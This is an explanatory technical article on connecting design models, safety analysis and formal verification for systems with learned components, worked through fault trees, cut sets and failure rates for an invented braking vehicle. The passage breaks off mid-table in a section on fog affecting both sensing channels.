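# Model-based safety analysis of systems with machine-learned components: connecting design models, safety analysis and formal verification

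## What are the three kinds of tool, and why do they not share information?

In model-based safety analysis, engineers describe a system in a machine-readable model and use it to compute how failures of the parts combine and spread until they endanger people. In the older practice, which is still common, an analyst reads the design documents and lists the possible failures by hand.

Engineers use three kinds of tool in this work, for design modelling, safety analysis and formal verification. A design model is a machine-readable description of a system's parts, connections, behaviour and requirements. Safety analysis is the study of how the system can fail and what harm follows. Formal verification proves, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model or program has a stated property. Each kind of tool has its own files and specialists, and each was developed before engineers began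 to put neural networks into vehicles and aircraft. All three are poorly suited to learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually neural networks.

### A vehicle that must brake

A hypothetical vehicle must brake for an obstacle in its path. Any numbers given for it are also invented. A learned detector marks obstacles in images from a camera, a radar senses obstacles separately, and a brake controller applies the brakes if either channel reports one. The vehicle therefore fails to brake if the controller fails, or if the camera channel and the radar both fail in the same encounter. The camera channel can fail because its hardware breaks, or because the detector misses the obstacle even though the hardware works.

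| Event, per encounter with an obstacle | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Brake controller fails | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Camera hardware fails | 1 in 100,000 |
| Learned detector misses the obstacle | 1 in 100 |
| Radar fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| Target: hazardous failures of the whole vehicle | at most 2 in 100,000 |

Real projects are similar. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller (2023) describes a Siemens rover that avoids collisions using ultrasonic distance sensors and a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that combines a radar, a camera and a neural network and runs only in simulation.

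### The design model

A systems engineer enters requirements, functions, parts and interfaces into a design modeling tool, often in SysML, the Systems Modeling Language. The tool produces diagrams and a record of which part serves which requirement. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, describe the design model as a central repository that replaces separate documents, which tend to become inconsistent with each other.

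Every modelling tool has a metamodel, which defines the kinds of element and link a model may contain. If the metamodel has "component" and "connection" but no "failure", an engineer can record a failure only as a comment, which no program will use in a calculation. Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024), in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, encountered this kind of limit when they wanted to describe machine-learning work in Capella, an existing modelling tool. They defined their own concepts and matched each one to the nearest Capella object, but the tool's restrictions hindered this, so their research programme had a plug-in built to bypass them.

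A metamodel defines which arrows an engineer may draw. A formal semantics defines mathematically what each expression in the language means, including each arrow. An arrow from the camera to the brake controller might mean that every image arrives, that only the latest one does, or that one arrives within some time limit. A colleague can guess the meaning from context, but a program has to be written with one fixed meaning. Two programs that interpret the arrow differently will compute different things from the same drawing.

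Design models also tend to leave out reasons. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) describes a design review in which an AI tool reads a systems engineer's model and finds a safety requirement with a value of 10 metres. The model gives no derivation or reference standard for the value and doesn't record who proposed it, so nobody can tell from the model whether 10 metres is a design target, a safety assumption or a verified figure. A safety engineer would treat each very differently.

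### The safety analysis

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which civil aviation calls "failure conditions". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a failure condition as a condition of the whole aircraft that can affect the aircraft or the people in it, caused by one or more failures together with the operating or environmental conditions. A failure here is either a loss of function (the part stops) or a malfunction (the part runs but does the wrong thing). In the usual chain of causes, as Zeller describes it, a fault, such as a cracked solder joint or a coding mistake, produces an error, which is a wrong internal state. The error becomes a failure once it shows outside the part, and the failure can lead to a hazard.

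Fault tree analysis works down from the hazard. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 for the launch control of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes one undesired event at the top, asks what could cause it, and joins the causes with logic gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur together. For the invented vehicle, the top event is "does not brake". An OR gate beneath it joins the controller's failure to an AND gate over the two sensing channels, and the camera channel has its own OR gate. A program can then list the tree's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the hazard.

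Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. In Shefa and Topcu's description, the analyst lists the ways each part could fail, finds the causes, and traces the effects on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failure modes for attention. The scores depend heavily on expert judgement. The method also considers failures largely one at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding harm that arises from a combination of failures.

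Both methods use a description of the design and knowledge of how its parts fail. For hardware, that knowledge comes from measurement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that FMEA was developed around random failures of physical components, with known mean times between them, and that software does not fail in this way because a design mistake is there from the start. Aviation has long accepted this distinction. According to Pai, its guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and require a stricter development process where the consequences are worse. The 1 in 100 for the learned detector is therefore odd beside the hardware figures in the table above, because no part has broken when the detector misses.

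The design model does not always contain what the safety analyst needs, even for basic failure logic. SMIRK has a radar, a camera with a network, and a brake, much like the invented vehicle. But its radar must first detect an object on a collision course, and only then does the network check whether the object is a pedestrian. A miss by either one prevents braking, so the two misses belong under an OR gate, whereas the invented vehicle has an AND gate. A model that records only parts and connections could look nearly the same for both. SMIRK's second check does help prevent "ghost braking", a hard stop for something that is not a pedestrian, which its developers also had to address.

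### Formal verification

A verifier (the program that carries out formal verification) takes a model or program and a property stated in precise logical form. It returns a proof that the property always holds or a counterexample, though on hard problems it may run out of time before finding either. For the invented vehicle, it might prove that the controller's software commands the brakes within a fixed time after either channel reports an obstacle. The proof covers only that property. It does not give a probability of failure or establish that the model resembles the real vehicle.

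Formal verification is hard to apply to learned components because the desired properties are hard to specify and the networks can be very large. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the question of how to specify formally that an image contains a car, but does not answer it. Engineers can specify narrower properties, such as that the network's output stays the same when the pixels change by less than a set amount. The report also finds that proof methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Awadid and colleagues describe two ways to check a network's robustness. One can run it on disturbed images and measure how far the output moves, or prove the property from the network's internal structure. Because proof is resource-intensive, they recommend testing first and attempting proof only once the tests look good.

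### What a learned component lacks

An ordinary component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an image for every situation. This affects all three tools. The design model shows the component as a box with inputs and outputs, but doesn't state how it behaves. The verifier has no property that means "finds obstacles". *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that traditional safety assessment relies on design artefacts or code, neither of which shows what a network has learned.

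The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, provides part of the missing specification. The standard automotive definition, cited in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers environment, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small: rural single-lane asphalt, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. Pai uses the same term for a description of the network's input space, which covers images rather than driving conditions. The phrase "clear daytime weather" does not determine which arrays of pixels belong in that space.

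### Levels of abstraction

That double meaning is a case of the first source of misalignment. The three tools describe the same system at different levels of abstraction, from the vehicle down through the function and the network to the executable code. SMIRK's documents allow a reader to follow one requirement most of the way:

- The vehicle shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
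- The recognition function shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives less than four seconds to collision.
- The function's rate of missed pedestrians shall not exceed 7% within 50 metres.
- In the data for the network, each labelled box shall be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that holds the pedestrian.

Read literally, the third line permits what the second forbids. The developers do know that a video gives the network many chances, and another of their requirements limits misses over sequences of five images. But that knowledge is only in their heads and in the accompanying prose, where no tool can check it. One remedy is a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

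At a lower level, engineers turn the trained network, a mathematical object, into instructions for a particular chip, and the resulting program may not behave exactly as the network does. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the draft aviation standard ED-324 addresses this with a model description detailed enough for the program to reproduce the network's computations, so that engineers need not repeat on the program the checks they made on the network.

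### Viewpoints, and the word "detected"

People at the same level can still want different things from a model. The architecture standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, which Awadid and colleagues quote, defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in the system, a concern as what matters to that person, and a viewpoint as the conventions for making and reading the description that addresses the concern. Awadid and colleagues describe systems engineering and machine-learning engineering as separate domains with different cultures and a relatively weak connection so far. The starting documents differ even within car making. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) notes that the general systems-engineering standard starts from an organisation's business mission, whereas the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 starts from an "item definition"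 with its own assumptions about how the vehicle behaves.

For the invented vehicle, five people could all write "the obstacle was detected" and mean this:

| Who | What "detected" means |
|---|---|
| System architect | An obstacle message reached the brake controller |
| Safety engineer | The event "detector misses the obstacle" did not occur in this encounter |
| Machine-learning engineer | In one image, the predicted box overlapped the labelled box by more than a threshold |
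| Software implementer | A routine returned "true" within its time limit |
| Certifier | Evidence shows that misses stay below the permitted rate throughout the operational design domain |

The machine-learning engineer's version is the most exact, but it can still mislead the others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure, intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, show two predicted boxes for a truck ahead that score the same on this measure, although one places the truck farther away than it is, which is the dangerous mistake. In the group's earlier simulations, average precision, a standard detection score, had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, while a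 score that also penalises such mistakes reached 0.93. The group devised the second score itself, so an independent test would be useful, but the direction of the result is plausible. *EPSM* (2025) constructs a starker case in which a car approaching from the left goes undetected until it causes a collision, while the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

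"Detected" can also refer to one image or to a series of images. In the aircraft system that Pai studies, a network looks for No Entry signs beside the taxiway, and a later step confirms a sign once at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection. Even if the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, the system can fail to confirm it in fewer than 2 taxi operations out of 10,000, provided that misses in successive images are independent of each other. Whether the learned component outputs the single-image detections or the confirmed result depends on where the engineer draws its boundary. An earlier description of the system put the confirmation step in the brake controller, but Pai moves it into the learned component. He also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as the loss of the alert function, although an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is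 running.

SMIRK's developers anticipated the problem and defined a separate verb for each component, so the radar "detects" objects and the network "identifies" pedestrians. This convention works within one project, for people who have read the document.

### Copying by hand

In most organisations, a person transfers information between the tools. Shefa and Topcu describe safety engineers who manually extract data from a design model that keeps changing, so the finished assessment holds only for the version they copied. *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with this approach, including analyses of old designs and errors in interpreting designs.

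Learned components make the copies go stale faster, because retraining is part of normal operation. The National Academies hold that the makers of a system in an open environment need to keep noticing new situations, collecting data and retraining. Suppose the makers of the invented vehicle retrain the detector on night scenes, and it now misses 1 obstacle in 50 because it has become worse in rain. The new network, perhaps a file in the common ONNX format, has the same name, inputs and outputs as the old one. The architect's model is still correct in what it records, but it doesn't show that the network has changed. The fault tree still contains the old rate of 1 in 100, and any existing proof covers only the old network, which is no longer in the vehicle.

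A changed requirement causes problems in the other direction. SMIRK's top speed is 70 km/h. At that speed a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, just within the 80 metres for which the developers set their accuracy target. If the limit were raised to 90 km/h, the car would cover 100 metres in the same time, well past that target and at the very edge of the distances that the data had to include. SMIRK's documents include a table that marks which data requirement serves which safety requirement. An engineer who changed the speed could use it to find the entries to reread, but would have to work out the new distances themselves.

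## How is a safety analysis computed from a design model?

A program can do much of this copying once engineers have recorded in a model how each component fails. It follows the failures along the connections between components, builds a fault tree for each hazard, reduces the tree to minimal cut sets and calculates the hazard's probability.

### Annotating the components

The design model of the invented vehicle already holds its parts and connections. A safety engineer adds an error model, which is the record of how each component can fail and how the failure reaches its neighbours. In its simplest form, an error model has one rule for each way an output can go wrong. Four rules cover the hazard "does not brake":

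| Component | Wrong output | Happens when |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | No image | C (the camera hardware fails) |
| Learned detector | No obstacle message | D (the detector misses the obstacle), or no image arrives |
| Radar | No obstacle message | R (the radar fails) |
| Brake controller | No brake command | B (the controller fails), or no message arrives from the detector and none from the radar |

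The letters stand for basic events, the failures that the analysis does not break down further. Each component's rule refers only to that component's own failures and to what reaches its inputs. The detector's rule doesn't involve the radar, so an engineer can write it without knowing what else is in the vehicle, and can reuse it in a vehicle that has no radar.

Real failures also depend on time and circumstance, which the four rules leave out. Ordinary fault trees leave them out too, because a basic event in a fault tree has either happened or not. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) separates the conditions under which a cause produces a fault from the conditions under which the fault does harm. For example, too much current destroys a device only if the device is switched on, and a pump without water overheats only after a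 while. Losing hydraulic supply affects an aircraft's ability to slow down on the ground only if the aircraft is landing.

People still have to think of the failures. For example, the analysis won't cover a radar message that arrives too late unless someone writes a rule for it. Sun and colleagues exclude finding hazards and their causes from the core of model-based safety analysis because they consider this work exploratory and dependent on expert knowledge.

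### From connections to a fault tree

The program starts from the hazard, a missing brake command, and looks up the controller's rule: B, or no message from either channel. It follows the connection from the controller's first input back to the detector, where the rule is D or no image. The next connection back leads to the camera, whose rule is simply C. The controller's second input leads to the radar and to R. When the program has substituted each rule into the one that refers to it, it has the whole tree:

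B or ((C or D) and R)

An analyst working by hand would draw the same tree. The program can also build trees for other hazards from the same connections. The vehicle brakes if either channel reports an obstacle, so a false report from one channel is enough to cause ghost braking. Once the engineer adds rules for false reports, the program produces a tree for ghost braking that joins the two channels with an OR gate. The radar therefore protects against missed obstacles but adds another way for the vehicle to brake when there is no obstacle.

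The program can then produce an FMEA from the fault trees by listing, for each basic event, the hazards it contributes to and any other events that must also occur to cause them. Unlike most manual FMEAs, this table also covers combinations of failures.

### Cut sets and probabilities

The program finds the cut sets by multiplying out the brackets. "(C or D) and R" becomes "(C and R) or (D and R)", so the tree has three minimal cut sets: {B}, {C, R} and {D, R}. {B} contains a single event, which is useful to know even before anyone has a probability for it. In civil aviation, assessors go through the cut sets to check that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and this vehicle would fail that check because of {B}.

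The program then multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results. With the invented figures:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per encounter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 1/1,000,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| {C, R} | 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 | 0.001 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| {D, R} | 1/100 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Total | | about 1.1 in 100,000 | |

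The target was at most 2 in 100,000, so the vehicle meets it. Adding the cut sets' probabilities slightly overestimates the total, because an encounter in which two cut sets occur together is counted twice. The exact formula, with lowercase letters for the probabilities, is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − r(1 − (1 − c)(1 − d))). Here its result differs from the sum by about one part in 100,000, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

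All the probabilities must use the same basis, in this case one encounter with an obstacle. Hardware data usually comes as failures per hour, so to convert it an engineer must first decide how long a failed radar could go unnoticed. Two radars with the same failure rate can have very different values of R if one tests itself every second and the other is tested by a mechanic once a year.

### The independence assumption

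Multiplying the probabilities in the last cut set assumes that the detector's misses and the radar's failures are independent. The radar must fail no more often when the detector misses than in other encounters, but the tree contains no evidence for this. If the radar failed in 1 of every 100 encounters where the detector had missed, instead of 1 in 1,000, that cut set alone would contribute 10 in 100,000, five times the target for the whole vehicle.

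Shared equipment is a common reason for failures to coincide. Suppose the camera and the radar share one power supply, P, which fails in 2 of every 100,000 encounters, while the controller has its own. The sensing part of the tree becomes "(C or D or P) and (R or P)". Multiplying this out gives {P}, {C, R}, {D, R}, {C, P}, {D, P} and {P, R}. The program discards the last three because each contains P, which alone is enough to cause the failure. The total rises to 3.1 in 100,000 and the vehicle misses its target, although no existing component has become less reliable.

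Safety engineers call this a common cause. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engine burst whose debris disables several parts of an aircraft at once. The xSAP tool lets the engineer declare a common cause and the faults it triggers, whether at once or in sequence. It treats all other faults as independent. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) instead changes the calculation, generalising dynamic and dependent tree theory, which handles fault trees whose basic events depend on one another. Both approaches need someone to know about the dependence. Bad weather that affects both the camera image and the radar is harder to declare than a shared cable, particularly when one of the components is learned.

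### Component fault trees and HiP-HOPS

The rules in the first table are close to what engineers write in a component fault tree. *ALFRED* (Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann, 2021) describes a component fault tree as a small fault tree that belongs to one component and attaches its failures to the component's ports, the points where data enters and leaves. A program can join these trees wherever ports are connected and then remove the port markings, which leaves a classic fault tree. Component fault trees can express exactly the same logic as classic ones, but they let an engineer who replaces a sensor replace its tree along with it.

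Höfig and colleagues tried the method on a radio-controlled car that brakes when either of two ultrasonic sensors detects an obstacle. Even this simple function required 22 output failure modes. The battery powers both sensors but exchanges no data with them, so it had no port through which its failure could propagate. Adding the battery to each sensor's fault tree would have made the tree specific to this car. Instead, they draw a separate dependency link, and the program adds the failures of the supporting hardware to every failure mode of the components that depend on it. They accept that this overestimates the risk. For example, software on a failed processor cannot send a false obstacle report, but the program still counts the processor failure as a cause of one.

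HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), from the University of Hull, also composes local failure logic. *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, by its developers Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, emphasises that it works backwards from the hazard, as in the braking example. A tool that works forwards has to insert each failure and each combination of failures and observe the result. The number of combinations rises from 16 for four basic events to about a trillion for forty. According to REF's *HiP-HOPS*, an entry in the United Kingdom's national research assessment, the time to build the trees grows only in proportion to model size, though analysing them can still be slow. This speed lets the tool examine many designs. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs,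 to look for cheap and reliable versions of a ship's fuel system. These are the developers' own accounts, but the argument for working backwards applies to any tool that does so.

### The error annex of AADL

The Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL) is a standard language, first developed for avionics, that describes software, hardware and which software runs on which processor. Its error annex adds failure information to that description. *The ADAPT Tool* (2008) defines an AADL error model as a stochastic automaton, a set of states with random events that move the component between them. The radar might have the states "working" and "failed", an event with a given failure rate that moves it from working to failed, and a rule that in the failed state it sends an omission to its neighbours.

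In *ALFRED* the battery needed a special link, but AADL has one for the similar case of software and its processor. *An architecture-based dependability modeling framework using AADL* (2007) explains that errors spread through connections and through bindings, which assign software to the hardware that runs it. If the model binds the detector to a processor, the processor's failure can spread to the detector.

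*Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2* (Feiler, Hudak and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the current version of the annex, which supplies a common vocabulary of error types, including missing service, wrong values and wrong timing. A component's annotation lists the error types the component may send, those it is guaranteed not to send and those it is expected to receive. A tool can then compare the two ends of each connection. If the detector may send late messages and the controller's annotation covers only missing ones, the tool reports an unhandled fault. This check needs no probabilities, so engineers can run it when they have little more than a sketch of the architecture. The annex also has three levels of detail: errors that pass between components, the states inside a component, and a whole subsystem summarized as one component with a few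 failure states.

### AltaRica and models with states

AltaRica, which researchers at Bordeaux University began in the late 1990s, is a language made for safety analysis. Its current version uses guarded transition systems. Suppose, to save power, the vehicle's radar sleeps until the camera hardware reports a fault. An AltaRica model gives the radar three states: standby, working and failed. Each transition between them has an event, a guard (the condition under which the event can occur) and an action (the change it makes):

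- "Start" can occur in standby once the camera has reported a fault, and it sets the radar to working.
- "Fail to start" competes with "start" under the same guard and has a fixed probability of winning.
- "Fail in operation" can occur only while the radar is working, after a random delay.

An equation then defines the radar's output, which is a message if the radar is working and an obstacle is in range. The order of events now matters, because the radar cannot fail in operation until the camera has failed, but the cut set {C, R} is the same whichever fails first. When order does not matter, a compiler can turn an AltaRica model into an ordinary fault tree. Otherwise, engineers use simulation or a Markov chain, which calculates the probability of being in each state over time. Dassault Aviation used an earlier version of the language to help certify the flight controls of its Falcon 7X business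 jet.

A power-steering unit made by Thyssenkrupp shows why engineers want models with states. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (Nagy, Graics and colleagues, 2020) describes the unit, which has two microcontrollers with three sensors each. A sensor that shuts down is easy to notice, but one that drifts seems to work while giving false readings. Two drifting sensors outvote the good one, after which the car may steer itself. A fault tree for a simplified version of the unit took 92 gates, and no ordinary fault tree could describe the full behaviour. The group instead reused the statecharts (diagrams of states and transitions) that the design engineers had already drawn, added the hardware failures and estimated the probabilities by simulation. The drawback of such models is the number of states. Ten components with three states each have 59,049 combinations,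 and the most dangerous ones are so rare that a simulation needs special sampling to reach them.

### Injecting faults into a formal model

In all three of these approaches, an engineer writes down how failures spread. With fault injection, the engineer starts from a formal model of normal behaviour, and a program works out how failures spread. The tool xSAP takes this model, a library of faults and instructions about which fault can affect which part. The library includes faults that make a signal stick at one value, take random values or gradually fall, and the engineer can make each fault permanent or occasional. xSAP combines these inputs into an extended model that includes both normal and faulty behaviour.

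xSAP then uses a model checker, a verifier that explores every state a model can reach. For the invented vehicle, each fault can be switched on or off, and the checker looks for combinations of faults under which an obstacle is present and the controller never commands the brakes. With only the radar's message stuck at "no obstacle", it finds no such case, because the camera channel still triggers the brakes. When the camera's hardware has failed as well, it finds one. xSAP collects the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that lead to the hazard. It can also produce the formula for the top event as a short program, so engineers can try different probabilities without repeating the search.

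This approach can find a path that no analyst thought of, such as a delayed message that resets a timer elsewhere. It requires a model of normal behaviour precise enough for a verifier, and the search grows quickly with the number of faults. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that FSAP, the predecessor of xSAP, produced flat fault trees that linked the hazard directly to the basic events, so a reviewer could not see which components a failure had passed through. Bittner and colleagues listed trees that follow the design's structure as future work. At the time, Boeing was evaluating their tool on an aircraft wheel brake.

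The approaches can also be combined. *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language*, by Stewart, Liu and colleagues, presents an annex that lets engineers describe component failures separately and add them to an AADL model of normal behaviour. NASA's report on the annex describes both implicit propagation, which follows from the normal behaviour as in xSAP, and explicit propagation, which the engineer declares. Explicit propagation suits failures that spread outside the modelled signals.

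### STPA, where nothing has to fail

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands, whereas every method so far starts from something going wrong in a component. The analyst draws the system as control loops, with the driver and the brake controller giving commands and the sensors sending back feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. The answers are called unsafe control actions, and the analyst then looks for ways each could happen.

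Suppose the radar cannot measure anything closer than two metres, and an obstacle at that distance has also dropped below the camera's view. The controller releases the brakes when neither channel reports an obstacle, so the vehicle slows down, stops detecting the obstacle at two metres and rolls into it. Every component has met its specification. B, C, D and R are all false, so the fault tree has no cut set for this accident and the figure of 1.1 in 100,000 doesn't include it. An STPA analyst would find it by asking what happens if braking ends too soon.

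STPA does not calculate a probability, so it cannot show that the vehicle meets its target. Sun and colleagues group it with fault tree analysis as a way to find causes before the computation begins. In their scheme, engineers correct the design errors they find at this stage, and only component faults and human errors go into the safety model. For the vehicle, the engineers would change the controller to hold the brakes until the car has stopped, so they would not need to estimate how often the old version rolled forward.

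### One model or two?

Safety engineers disagree about whether the failure logic belongs in the design model. Sun and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, tools such as FSAP inject faults into the design model and reuse its normal behaviour. In the second, the AADL annex extends the design model with failure information. In the third, engineers use AltaRica or component fault trees to build a separate safety model by referring to the design's structure. Each successive arrangement gives engineers more freedom to describe complicated failures, but the tools do less to keep the failure description consistent with the design.

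The main argument for annotating the design model is that it helps keep the safety analysis consistent with the design. Feiler and colleagues observe that manual methods take so much labour that teams often apply them only once in a system's life and check the resulting documents for consistency by reading them. With an annotated model, a program can repeat the analysis whenever the design changes. If the retrained detector misses 1 obstacle in 50 instead of 1 in 100, an engineer changes one number and the program recalculates the total as 2.1 in 100,000, just over the target. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) adds that links between design and safety information confine the effect of a design change to a small part of the safety analysis. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that an early notation from the 1990s kept its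 error model separate from the system model, and that the two tended to become inconsistent as the design evolved.

Supporters of a separate model can point to failures that do not follow the design's connections. Debris and electromagnetic interference can reach components that are not supposed to interact, and a program that derives propagation only from normal interactions will not find these paths. The AADL annex lets engineers define extra propagation paths, but they must first know that the paths exist. A separate model can also leave out detail that the safety analyst does not need. A design model of the controller may contain hundreds of signals and timing values, while the analyst needs to know only whether a message arrives. In an injected model, the analyst has to accept the designer's level of detail.

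An analyst who works independently of the architect may also catch errors in the architecture. Consistency, in the sense Sun and colleagues use, means that both models have the same architecture, not that the architecture is right. If the architect left out a shared power supply, every fault tree generated from the drawing will lack it too, but an analyst who builds a model from the wiring might notice the omission. An analyst who copies the architect's drawing into another tool, as a busy one is likely to do, loses that chance.

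Some approaches lie between the two positions. According to the specification of EAST-ADL, a language for vehicle electronics, error behaviour must be modelled in a separate view, but that view is linked to the safety requirements. *INSiDER* (2021) keeps two models in their own tools and connects them through a third, the reference model, which records which of their elements correspond. A program can then detect disagreements between the two models and synchronise them. For a design that changes every week, annotation seems the better starting point, as long as somebody checks the failure paths against the physical vehicle as well as the design model.

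### What the 2025 review found

Shefa and Topcu reviewed how researchers connect three early-stage methods to design models: FMEA, functional hazard analysis, and functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP). Analysts use functional hazard analysis to work out what harm follows if a function is lost or goes wrong. FFIP simulates how a disturbance moves through flows of energy, material and signals, and labels each function healthy, degraded or lost. Shefa and Topcu rate FFIP as the best of the three at finding harm from interactions, although its basic form gives neither probabilities nor severities. Most published work on making these connections nevertheless concerns FMEA.

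The review sorts the work into four groups:

- A program translates the design model into a safety language. One generator turns several kinds of SysML diagram into AltaRica and simulates the result to fill in an FMEA table.
- A custom program reads the design model and drafts an FMEA, which safety experts then revise.
- The modelling tool has a ready-made package. In the one for SysML, an "FMEAItem" links a part of the design to its failure mode, causes, effects and scores.
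- Engineers enter failure information by hand in ordinary design diagrams. Only this group included functional hazard analysis and FFIP, and it doesn't produce the usual tables.

Translation between languages can lose information. The other three approaches avoid this by keeping the safety data in the design tool, but the model can become so crowded that neither designers nor safety engineers can read it easily. Shefa and Topcu found no common framework or standard for integration, and suggest that the text-based form of SysML v2 could help.

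In their comparison table, translation and ready-made packages need no human supervision to generate the safety documents, but according to the conclusion, all four approaches still require significant human effort. Both can be true if the table covers only the generation step. For example, the SysML-to-AltaRica generator fills in its FMEA table automatically, but an engineer still has to check that the translation preserved the design's meaning.

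## What changes in the analysis when a component is learned?

In the invented vehicle's fault tree, event D (the detector misses the obstacle) and event R (the radar fails) are both represented by a letter and a probability, and the program multiplies the probabilities. But the detector can miss an obstacle in an image even when no part has broken. The network computes the wrong answer for that image, and would do so again if given the same image.

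### A miss without a broken part

A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, as Pai points out, so identical images always produce identical outputs. Chance enters only through the images that the camera happens to deliver. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as a sum over all possible images:

probability of failure = sum over all images x of wrong(x) × Pr(x)

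Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network's answer for image x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. wrong(x) depends on the network, while Pr(x) depends on its surroundings. Selling the vehicle in a rainier country therefore changes Pr(x) and the detector's failure probability, even if the software stays the same.

The score on a test set estimates this sum from a sample of images that somebody chose. The score is an average, so it doesn't show which images the network gets wrong. The average is also right only if each kind of image appears in the sample about as often as it does on the road.

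Redundancy also works differently for a learned component. If two radars fail independently, each in 1 of 1,000 encounters, both fail together in 1 of 1,000,000. But two copies of the detector that process the same image miss the same obstacles, so the pair still misses 1 in 100. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of duplicating one.

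Fitting a new part does not repair a fault in a learned component. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) divides a network's error into three parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, which better training can reduce. The second is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier, which a different architecture can reduce. The third comes from ambiguity in the data, such as images that two people would label differently. Training cannot remove this third part, but more careful data collection can help.

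Errors also cluster in time. Successive camera images of an obstacle differ little, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next image. The error rate per encounter therefore differs from the error rate per image. The fault tree needs the rate per encounter, but a test set usually gives the rate per image.

### Safety of the intended functionality

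ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic equipment. Its companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without such a malfunction, for example because a function cannot perceive its environment correctly or an algorithm copes badly with variations in sensor input. According to its introduction, these factors are especially relevant to machine learning.

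ISO defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can be insufficiencies of specification or of performance. When the invented vehicle released its brakes two metres from an obstacle and rolled into it, the specification was insufficient, because the controller did what it required. When the detector misses an obstacle in fog, its performance is insufficient, though the specification may be adequate. Fog is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

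Engineers who follow the standard identify the hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and look for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. They can then change the system, restrict its use (by banning driving in fog, for example) or hand control back to the driver. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Engineers can test known scenarios, such as driving in fog, but can only estimate the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has thought of. The 2022 edition added a clause on what to watch for once the vehicle is on the road. ISO marked that edition for revision in October 2025 and has approved work on a second edition.

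### Two channels in the same fog

Triggering conditions matter most when they affect more than one channel. Suppose that fog covers 5% of the invented vehicle's encounters and that both the detector and the radar do worse in it. (Real radar copes with fog fairly well, so heavy rain might be a more realistic culprit, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

| Invented figures | Fog | Clear weather | Average over all encounters |
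|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 5% | 95% | |
| Detector misses | 10% | 0.5% | 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.5% = 0.975% |
| Radar fails | 1% | 0.05% | 5% × 1% + 95% × 0.05% = 0.0975% |

The averages are almost exactly the earlier figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so a safety engineer who received only the averages would see no reason to change the fault tree. The chance that both channels fail in the same encounter is nevertheless much higher:

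| Calculation | Both channels fail, per 100,000 encounters |
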